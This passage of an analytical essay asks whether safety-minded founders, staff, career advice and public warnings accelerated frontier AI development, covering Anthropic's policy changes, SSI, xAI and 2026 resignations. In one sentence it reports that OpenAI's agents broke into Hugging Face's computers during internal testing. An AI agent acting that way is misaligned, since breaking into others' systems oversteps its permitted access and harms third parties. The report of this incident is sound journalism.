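Anthropic's main safeguard against going too fast was a policy, published in September 2023, that sorted models into AI safety levels, or ASLs, by how dangerous they might be. Higher levels required stronger protections, and the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before the protections were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own, which is the best evidence that a race to the top can happen.

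Anthropic began loosening its commitments as its models approached the higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the 2023 version of its safety policy, it had promised to define ASL-4 before its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having published a definition of ASL-4, as the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out. The company answered that the 2023 version was out of date.

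A larger change came in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) reports that the new policy lets Anthropic release models it has classified as dangerous, on certain conditions. The company blamed competition and the lack of federal regulation. A spokeswoman told Time that discussions of safety "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". That same month Amodei said in an interview, quoted in Savine's *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things even harder.

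Max Tegmark responded that the AI companies themselves were to blame for the race. He called Anthropic perhaps the most striking case because it had always talked so much about safety. *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, from the AI Now Institute, quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who was not surprised. She thinks Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots do now, and that it was dropping a "veneer of safety".

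Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has given a more sympathetic account of when a lab should stop, though he speaks only for himself. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause might persuade governments and other companies to take the danger seriously, or whether they might laugh and carry on. If every leading lab waits until it is confident that the others will follow, none will stop, even though this is sensible advice for any one company. Anthropic's founders had hoped that their lab would be the exception.

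Anthropic still shows some restraint. On 7 April 2026 it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected partners could use the model to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Withholding it cost Anthropic sales and protected a lot of computer systems, but would have slowed AI development only if Anthropic had also stopped using the model and building on it. The report also showed every rival what was now possible.

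### Is the world better off with Anthropic?

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is one of the most careful defences of Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before leaving to help design Claude's character. He nevertheless puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the only good reason to try is that somebody else might do it first. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies continue.

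Carlsmith nevertheless believes that the good Anthropic does probably outweighs what it adds to the race. A leading lab can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, show other companies how to test for it, and support regulation with a credibility that outsiders lack. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure of Anthropic's overall effect than he would like to be, and he is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

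Carlsmith also distinguishes a broken promise from an intention that changed. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's reluctance to push the frontier was sincere, even though it eventually gave way, because the company made sacrifices to avoid doing so. That is a fair defence of the founders' honesty, but a sincere intention that gives way under competition offers little protection when the competition gets worse.

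One reader said Carlsmith's essay read like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Others thought he had weighed the same considerations differently. He was about to receive shares in Anthropic, which he acknowledged could bias him, so his conclusion deserves a little less weight than the arguments on both sides.

Another defence is that critics care too much about when AI arrives. If people who worry about AI refuse to work at the frontier, AI may arrive slightly later, but the people who build it will worry less about it. Someone who thinks the character of the leading lab matters more than a delay of a few months can accept that Anthropic sped up AI and still be glad it exists. This argument depends on Anthropic behaving differently from its rivals when it matters, so it becomes less convincing each time Anthropic weakens a commitment.

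### What its researchers and customers would have done

Carlsmith warns that imagining the industry without Anthropic is misleading unless one also imagines what its staff would be doing instead. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI would then have kept the people who knew most about scaling, and might have built GPT-4 sooner. The founders would also have kept arguing for caution there, though they had usually lost those arguments. The split may therefore have slowed OpenAI a little for a year or two. Two companies also had to spend money and computing power discovering many of the same things separately.

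Some of the founders might have followed Christiano, who, as Alexander mentions, left OpenAI to start an alignment nonprofit. They could have done useful research there but could not have trained a frontier model. Or Tallinn may be right that they would have started the same company with venture capital. In that case, his refusal to invest would have changed who owned Anthropic, and perhaps how soon it started selling, but not whether there was another competitor.

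Anthropic has since hired thousands of people. Many were already engineers and researchers at other technology companies, and without Anthropic a good number would have worked on AI at OpenAI or Google. Others joined because they wanted to work on safety and might have refused a job at either. Anthropic has added this second group to the frontier labs' workforce, although some of them do safety research that the other labs might not have paid for.

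Without Anthropic, its customers would mostly have bought from OpenAI or Google. But competition tends to make products better and cheaper, so with less choice they would probably have spent less overall. Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's revenue would have gone to rivals, but if they had captured 75% of its $17 billion that quarter, the industry would have earned about $4 billion less.

*Anthropic AI made the right call* drew the opposite conclusion about investors in 2024. It argued that if several companies have equally good models, none can charge high prices, so investors should expect smaller profits and put less money into the industry as a whole. In its example, investors would give each of two equal rivals only a third of what they might have invested in a dominant OpenAI. That was a reasonable prediction, but it is hard to reconcile with a single company committing to $895 billion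 of future spending. Investors seem to have feared missing out more than they feared low profits.

In the short run, much of that spending only shifts computing power from one lab to another, because factories can make a limited number of advanced chips each year and OpenAI or Google can't have a chip that Anthropic is using. Over several years, orders this large encourage chipmakers and power companies to build more capacity than they otherwise would, and that extra capacity is available to every lab, including those that never promised to be careful.

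## Did xAI, Safe Superintelligence and other breakaway labs add to the race?

xAI did add to the race, mainly by spending enormous sums on computing power, but fear of AI was only part of Elon Musk's reason for starting it. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has a better claim to have grown out of worries about safety. It appears to have released nothing by early December 2026, so its effect on the race has been small so far. Each new lab also makes it harder for the industry to agree to slow down.

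### The 2023 board crisis at OpenAI

SSI exists partly because OpenAI's directors tried to remove Sam Altman and failed. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora. Altman and Greg Brockman held the other two seats. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sutskever and others had given the board about 70 pages of internal messages and other documents, which contained allegations that Altman had misled executives and directors, particularly about safety.

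The directors mostly complained that Altman had been dishonest, including about safety. Toner later said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. But Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in to run OpenAI, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Altman and Sutskever also had a personal quarrel, because Altman had reduced Sutskever's role the month before.

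Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Altman returned on 22 November, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

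AI development might not have slowed much if OpenAI's board had refused to reinstate Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so most of the staff could have continued their work there after a few disrupted months. The board also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he refused. A merger would have reversed Anthropic's 2021 split from OpenAI and left one fewer competitor.

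The failed attempt to dismiss Altman weakened the people at OpenAI most inclined to resist him. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on how to control superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but people familiar with the team's work told journalists that the team never received close to that much. Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety and moved to Anthropic, while Sutskever started a new lab.

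### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that his co-founders were Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. In its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, the company promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company would do nothing else until it had built one. It would have no chatbot to sell, so its researchers would not have to worry about the next launch.

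In the same statement, SSI says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. As of July 2026 it had not released any notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This secrecy stops rivals from copying SSI's methods, whereas the GPT-3 paper made OpenAI's easy to copy. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether SSI is keeping safety ahead.

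Safety was probably a large part of Sutskever's motive for founding SSI. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, lost his position there after moving against Altman, and in 2025 refused to sell SSI to Meta, which would have made him very rich. He may also have wanted to run his own lab after falling out with Altman.

Investors seem to have been paying mostly for Sutskever's reputation. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by February 2025 SSI was seeking at least another billion at more than $30 billion. It got that valuation in March, when it had no revenue and about 20 employees, which works out to roughly $1.5 billion per employee.

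Some of SSI's money came from companies already deeply involved in AI. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested. Alphabet could have spent its share on DeepMind instead. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which also backed SSI, had invested in other AI labs too. SSI therefore probably diverted more money from other AI work than it added to the field, although a famous scientist with a new idea may have persuaded some investors to put more into AI overall.

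SSI had promised to ignore commercial pressure, but Gross, one of its founders, left after a year for Meta, one of the world's largest advertising companies. He moved in the summer of 2025, shortly after Meta's offer to buy SSI failed. SSI stayed independent, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. He later said that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

Sutskever has since become less sure of the plan to release nothing before superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. A lab that sells nothing does little to provoke competitors, but it gives governments and the public no chance to prepare for what it is building.

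On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and would supply it with its newest chips, increasing SSI's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the investment at about $5 billion, on top of $7 billion already raised, and suggested that NVIDIA would probably recover the money through chip sales. The $12 billion total is a little over 1% of the future spending that Anthropic disclosed in November.

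The deal could also speed up other labs indirectly, through Nvidia. Nvidia saw SSI's closely guarded research before investing, and the two companies plan to use SSI's insights to improve Nvidia's current and future computing systems. OpenAI and most of SSI's other rivals also buy those systems.

SSI might also have made an important advance in capabilities. An ordinary language model stops learning when its training ends, and it retains what it reads afterwards only for that conversation. In August, Globes cited experts who believed that SSI had found a way for a model to keep changing its own parameters as it reads. They were much less sure that SSI had made AI safer. Labs normally test a model before releasing it, and those tests would be less informative if the model kept changing afterwards. Globes also cited opinions that SSI had stopped such changes from weakening a model's safety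 training, but all of this was speculation about a model that hardly anyone had seen.

According to the same article, some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and one of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first model within days. Safe Superintelligence seems not to have launched one by early December.

So far there is little sign that SSI has changed what its rivals release, since it has given them nothing to respond to. It has also taken few of their staff. Globes put its workforce at just over 50, while OpenAI employs thousands.

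### xAI

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Musk signed, asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced xAI in July. A six-month pause would hardly have held xAI back, because it was nowhere near having such a model, and would have given it time to catch up. Musk later said he had not expected anyone to pause and wanted to be on record as recommending it.

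Musk gave a safety reason for starting xAI. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he wanted to create a "third option" besides OpenAI and Google, an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. This argument is weak because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with mice in experiments.

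The movement had some connection with xAI from the beginning through Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who became an adviser. But xAI was often less careful than the labs Musk distrusted. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its competitors usually published, days after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Sam Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. xAI published a report the following month.

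Musk had been worried about AI since 2012, so his fear was probably sincere. But he had also lost a fight for control of OpenAI, watched it become famous without him, and objected to what he saw as its chatbot's left-wing politics. Those would have been reasons enough to start xAI in 2023, when every large technology company wanted a rival to OpenAI. His earlier fear still matters indirectly, because without it he might never have helped found OpenAI, and then he would not have had a former company to compete with.

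xAI's main contribution to the race was computing power. In 2024 it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis and, by its own account, had them running in 122 days. It doubled the number in another 92. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that a project of that size would normally take years. xAI then began a second site nearby, designed to use more than a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

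The Information reported in 2024 that Altman had told Microsoft executives he was worried xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI announced a $500 billion data centre project in January 2025. It would have wanted far more computing power anyway, so xAI's data centre construction probably made an existing plan more urgent.

Much of xAI's money was new to the field. It raised $12 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in one round in January 2026, partly from Middle Eastern state funds. Some of these investors might otherwise have bought shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in a deal that valued the lab at $250 billion. SpaceX's income from rocket launches and satellite internet could then pay for AI, and without Musk that income would almost certainly have gone to something else.

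xAI recruited its eleven other founding members from places such as DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. None of these companies depended on the people it lost, and at least half of the founders had left xAI again by early 2026.

There is less evidence that xAI changed the timing of other labs' releases. By July 2026 the combined company was preparing a model with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, described the model as meant to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were both already available to customers. A lab trying to match existing models puts less pressure on the leading labs than one about to overtake them.

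OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company did release new models close together that month, all covered in *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). But the newsletter also reports that OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so a rival's schedule was not the only influence on when the model launched publicly.

### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had also raised concerns about Altman before his dismissal, and ran the company for a few days afterwards. She left in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab the following February. Safety seems to have been a minor motive. The lab promised to share good safety practices and help outside researchers, but its main aim was to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to people's needs. Its first product, released in October 2025, lets customers train openly available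 models for their own purposes.

Thinking Machines, by comparison, raised $2 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $12 billion, without claiming that safety was its whole purpose. Well-known researchers had also left Google to start Cohere and Character.AI, and others had left DeepMind and Meta to start the French lab Mistral, none of them because of a dispute over safety. Sutskever could therefore probably have raised billions for an ordinary AI company in 2024. His concern about safety may better explain why SSI had no product than why he helped start another lab.

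### Do splits slow down the leader?

A split can slow the leading lab because the people who leave take unwritten knowledge with them, as may have happened to OpenAI when Anthropic's founders left. The new lab also has to repeat much of the old lab's work.

Sutskever's departure from OpenAI suggests that a big enough lab can lose little when a leading researcher leaves. In its announcement, NVIDIA credits him with leading the research behind OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, four months after he left, so his colleagues evidently knew enough to finish the work. OpenAI did lose whatever he would have discovered next.

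People also move back to the labs they left. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired two of Thinking Machines' co-founders and one of their colleagues, so it can now use anything useful they learned while they were away.

Splitting up researchers can even speed up the field, because a large lab has to choose which ideas get its chips, and a new lab can pursue one it rejected. If SSI really has built a model that keeps learning, Sutskever may have got there sooner by leaving. A split is most likely to slow AI when the few people with certain knowledge leave and do much the same work elsewhere. Anthropic's founders in 2021 fit that description better than anyone who left OpenAI in 2024.

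### Do splits make agreement harder?

If a pause required every lab to accept, and each independently had a 90% chance of accepting, the chance that all would accept would be 81% with two labs and 53% (0.9⁶) with six.

Those numbers roughly match the American industry. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and SSI are all trying to build very advanced AI. People who said they feared the technology founded OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI. Without those four labs, Google and Meta might have been the main American developers, although Microsoft and Amazon would probably have spent more on their own models. Any agreement would still have had to account for Chinese labs.

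The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Labs do not decide independently, and a reluctant one may join when the others do. A law binds six companies as easily as two. Some breakaway labs might also be unusually willing to sign, since Musk has asked for a pause and Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down.

But voluntary agreements also depend on trust, and the leaders of breakaway labs tend to trust one another less than ordinary competitors do. Musk spent two years suing Altman for breaking a promise about OpenAI's purpose. Sutskever helped compile the documents accusing Altman of dishonesty. Either might support a pause in principle and still doubt that Altman would keep to it.

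## Did career advice send safety-minded people to build AI faster?

Career advice sent some safety-minded people into jobs that made AI more capable, though probably fewer than critics think. In the best published figures, which come from a training programme called MATS, most alumni went into safety work. The advice probably did more to speed up AI before 2020, when the labs were small and one good recruit made more difference.

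### What 80,000 Hours advised

80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, grew out of effective altruism in Oxford in 2011. By the mid-2010s it was telling readers that reducing the risks of AI was among the most valuable things they could do. Few places offered that work, and OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, money and computers, so people who followed the advice often went to work at a lab.

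80,000 Hours interviewed Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, on its podcast in July 2017. In November 2018 it interviewed two engineers, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, about the quickest way into jobs at AI labs. Ziegler had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, and been hired. 80,000 Hours suggested that many others might be able to do the same. Ziegler was later first author on a 2019 OpenAI paper that applied human feedback to language models, an early step towards ChatGPT.

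In October 2022, 80,000 Hours published anonymous answers from people in the field, who disagreed about whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. In June 2023, it reviewed lab jobs as a career, including jobs unrelated to safety. It thought many of them could do a lot of good, but warned that some could do substantial harm and that readers should probably avoid certain roles. Koehler (2023), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, judged that the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, even outside research and engineering. Selling subscriptions, for example, helps pay for the next model. Alignment research was one of the exceptions.

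This warning was frank, but it came three years after GPT-3 and half a year after ChatGPT. The organisation revised the review in May 2024 because the previous year's events had made it more worried about the companies. Under the same title, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) summed up their view as "it's complicated", because the answer depended heavily on the role, the company and the person. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* still listed the leading companies "as of summer 2024", a date before coding agents gave engineers a new way to speed up their own lab's research.

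### Conferences and the job board

Effective altruists also met lab leaders in person. Musk spoke on a panel about AI at the movement's 2015 conference, EA Global, four months before OpenAI launched. Landau-Taylor writes that leaders of effective altruism invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at these conferences from 2015 until 2022, when prominent people in the movement began to criticise the labs publicly. He believes this pipeline supplied a substantial fraction of the labs' top research talent, but gives no figures. His claim is easy to believe for the safety teams and Anthropic's early staff, but much harder for Google DeepMind, which could recruit from nearly every good computer science department in the world.

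80,000 Hours' job board caused a more specific dispute. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat. But Sutskever and Leike had also just resigned, and that July Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing any OpenAI jobs. He thought the company had shown that it could not be trusted, and that listing its jobs gave it credibility with the people whose trust it should have had to earn.

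Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. He had already cut the listings to information security and direct safety work, dropping roles with a looser connection to safety. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody could steal its models.

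Barnes's argument about security is a good one as far as speed is concerned, because a stolen model would give another developer a sudden jump forward, but it doesn't answer Arnold's point about credibility. A reader who finds an OpenAI job on a board for people who want to do good may well take it as a recommendation, despite any disclaimers. When 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI in 2025, a critic complained that jobs at AI companies were at the top of its job board that week, and suggested flagging them or sending readers to the article on the risks first.

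### Where the trainees went

MATS, which began in late 2021, pairs people new to alignment with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, published a count of what its alumni were doing, based on their LinkedIn profiles and personal websites. He found information on 242 of the 292 people who had finished the programme before 2025. Of those, about 80% worked on AI safety and 10% on capabilities. The rest were studying or had gone into jobs such as teaching, consulting and trading.

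Most of the capabilities jobs were at smaller companies. Kidd estimated that only about six alumni were doing capabilities work at a frontier lab. Of those working on safety, 34% were at nonprofits and 27% at companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest were independent researchers, academics or government staff. So for each MATS alum building capabilities at a frontier lab, about ten were doing safety work at a company.

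An earlier MATS survey looked even better, with only one of the 72 alumni who responded saying they worked on capabilities. But fewer than half of those invited responded, and people who had gone to build AI may have been reluctant to tell an alignment programme. The later count is more reliable because it didn't depend on alumni responding.

The count of MATS alumni still depends on job titles. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions may count as a safety researcher while making the product more useful, as Ziegler's case suggests. MATS also chooses people who want to do alignment research and trains them for it, so its alumni are the least likely of the movement's recruits to end up in capabilities. Readers of career advice who joined OpenAI or DeepMind as general engineers in 2018 may have ended up there more often, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count of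 them.

### How much does one more engineer add?

People who take capabilities jobs often say that somebody else would have filled the post. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers, each of whom does one unit of work a year. A safety-minded engineer takes the last job, and the runner-up would have done 0.9 units. The engineer therefore adds 0.1 units, or about 0.1% of the lab's output, instead of 1%. If progress depended only on engineers, the lab would gain about nine hours of progress over the year rather than nearly four days.

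That is a very small amount of harm, and the reasoning is sound if the lab has exactly 100 posts. But a lab with plenty of money and too few good applicants may hire everyone above a certain standard. It would then have hired the runner-up as well, so the engineer adds the whole unit.

The effect on the field also depends on where the runner-up goes. Suppose that person joins a rival lab and displaces someone who would have done 0.81 units of work and who then leaves AI. The first lab has gained 0.1 units and the rival 0.09, so the field has gained 0.19. If more people are displaced in turn before anyone leaves AI, the total approaches one engineer's full output. 80,000 Hours made much the same point in a 2015 article, *"Replaceability" isn't as important as you might think*, in which it backed away from its earlier emphasis on replaceability.

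This calculation is least accurate when a whole movement relies on it. Suppose 20 of the lab's 100 engineers joined because of the movement's advice. Each can say that the next applicant was 90% as good, but that applicant may have come through the same conferences. If all 20 had stayed away, the lab would have had to search more widely and might have found replacements only 70% as productive. Its output would then have been 94 units instead of 100. The 20 engineers each thought they were adding 0.1%, but together they would have added about 6%, or three weeks of the lab's work each year.

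The 90% figure also doesn't fit every job. It is plausible for an ordinary engineer at a company with thousands of staff. It is much less plausible for Sutskever at OpenAI in 2015 or for the few people who led the training of GPT-3, and those hires mattered most to the speed of AI.

Safety researchers are replaceable too. Someone who is 10% better than the next applicant for an alignment team adds a tenth of a researcher's work, unless the lab creates the post for them. People in the movement have often argued that one more capabilities researcher makes almost no difference among thousands, while one more safety researcher matters a good deal among a few hundred. That is a fair reason to do safety research, but it doesn't justify taking a capabilities job first to build skills unless the person later switches to safety.

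### Influence from inside

The skills argument was somewhat convincing in the 2010s, when hardly anyone outside the labs knew how to train a large model. The case for joining a safety team was stronger, because if all alignment researchers stayed away, a lab might have a weaker safety team or none.

Scott Alexander made the case for staying on good terms with AI labs in a 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He found the relationship odd, comparing it to oil companies and Greenpeace going to the same parties, but he noted that the labs funded safety research and gave safety researchers access to their newest models. He argued that treating the labs as enemies might also turn AI researchers in general against the safety movement, which needed to recruit some of them. And since only a company that cared about safety could be shamed into slowing down, he thought a campaign of shame might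 put Facebook ahead.

All of this depends on whether safety-minded employees change what a lab does. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against joining a lab because one more researcher is unlikely to change what it does. The post argues that no lab has a workable plan for aligning a system smarter than people, and that labs spend most of their resources making models more capable. A researcher who did find something important might also have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

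The post's test is perhaps too strict for one person, since few jobs anywhere would substantially improve humanity's chances. Its point about secrecy is harder to dismiss, because research that stays inside one lab can't make the others safer, and that removes part of the reason for doing it at a frontier lab.

Safety staff can also help a lab without writing any code, because their presence reassures regulators, customers and nervous recruits even if nobody listens to them. The movement's advice also made it respectable to accept a company's offer, when some of the most conscientious people might otherwise have taken a university salary and become independent critics or government advisers.

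Pay gives people a further reason to think well of their employer. An employee whose shares will be worth millions if the company does well may not notice the shares affecting their judgment about whether it should slow down. This effect is hard to measure, because someone who has come to trust a lab after seeing it from inside will sound much the same as someone swayed by pay. Carlsmith acknowledged the possible bias before joining Anthropic.

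### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his shares would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Mills (2026) quotes him in *Scoop* as saying that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Unlike most people who leave labs over safety, he had been directly increasing capabilities.

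Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the stakes. He wrote that those at Anthropic had, but felt they must get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought a private company had no business taking such a gamble. He asked his former colleagues to stop accepting the race as inevitable and to call for different conditions, though he did not tell them to quit. He was hopeful that the American labs could agree to limit their pace.

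Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also believed that Anthropic was trying its best, although it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His colleague Sam Marks added that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

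These replies dispute remarkably little. Hubinger and Marks both stayed, presumably because they thought they could do more good there, but neither reply argues much for this. Staff who want a slowdown can at least ask for one from inside, as more than 1,300 lab employees had done in a July letter.

Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in something terrible if they carry on. Benton joined METR, an independent organization that tests how dangerous AI systems are. Benton thinks governments won't restrain the companies as long as nobody outside can see how fast the models are improving or whether a company has lost control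 of one. People who have worked inside a lab know what to look for, so outside testing is one of the better uses of their experience. But METR can examine only what the companies let it see or what the law makes them disclose.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, made public at the start of October, raised the question of what safety staff contribute to a launch. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. That summer, OpenAI's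 agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during internal testing. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

In his reports, Robinson told the public about dangers that OpenAI might otherwise have kept private. The reports also made each launch look more careful than he later said it was. After three and a half years he was already one of the company's longest-serving employees, so few of his colleagues can have joined when it was still a small research lab.

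### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern neural networks, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admits that he ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing what he loved. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he grants that there are real reasons to stay at these companies, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's wish to release its next model. He also rejects the argument that each American company must win because the others, or China, would be worse.

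Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in the matter, but the existence of well-funded alternatives like LawZero also weakens an old excuse for joining a lab. In 2018, someone who wanted to do well-funded alignment research had few other choices. By late 2026 there were several, although none could offer the newest private models to study.

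Shaya Zarkesh, who had run Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, made a related argument on 1 December. He had left about three months earlier, no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), he thinks the company's belief that it is uniquely trustworthy has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. If he is right, safety-minded recruits may do harm by strengthening that belief, even when their own research is useful.

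How an exodus affected the speed of AI development would depend on who left. People who put safety first are more common on safety teams, and if they were the only ones to follow Bengio's advice, the labs would lose many of their internal critics but few of the people who make models more capable. Someone with Coxon's job has a much better reason to leave. Staff can also change a lab's plans by threatening to leave. OpenAI's staff did this to stop the bidding war in 2017, but they also did it to bring Altman back in 2023.

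## Did warnings of danger attract investors and governments?

Warnings about AI attracted some money and a good deal of official attention, but products, revenue and rivalry with China attracted far more. Warnings can backfire because saying that a technology may soon end the world implies that it will soon be powerful. An investor or a general may believe this but ignore the advice to be careful, thinking instead of profits or of a weapon that a rival could get first.

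### Landau-Taylor's argument

Landau-Taylor gave the fullest version of this argument in January 2025. He argues that in the 2010s the movement convinced software entrepreneurs that superhuman AI was possible and supremely powerful, so they founded labs to build it, and that the movement is now making the same mistake with governments. He expects the American government to respond by funding military research, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. Rules meant to slow the companies would then only move the work to the state, probably with the same researchers. He predicts that people from the movement will take jobs at military labs and keep talking about safety.

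He also doubts that a delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems, so the government might be less capable of dealing with AGI in 2032 than in 2027. Nobody knows when AGI will come, so a delay can't be timed to make it arrive at a better moment. He would prefer that people who fear AI work on improving governments, universities and companies.

His most damaging claim is that two of the movement's leaders, including the head of MIRI, already knew the argument that publicity could start an arms race and found it entirely plausible. In 2013 he asked them why they thought raising awareness would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that neither argued that the benefits would be greater or seemed especially interested in the question. He admits that the prediction was wrong in one respect, because he and others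 had imagined a contest between countries, like the space race, and the actual contest was between American companies seeking profit.

### What the leaders said in 2013

No public record exists of the conversation Landau-Taylor remembers, but MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript of a discussion from the same year. In that discussion, on 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, argued about strategy with Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford.

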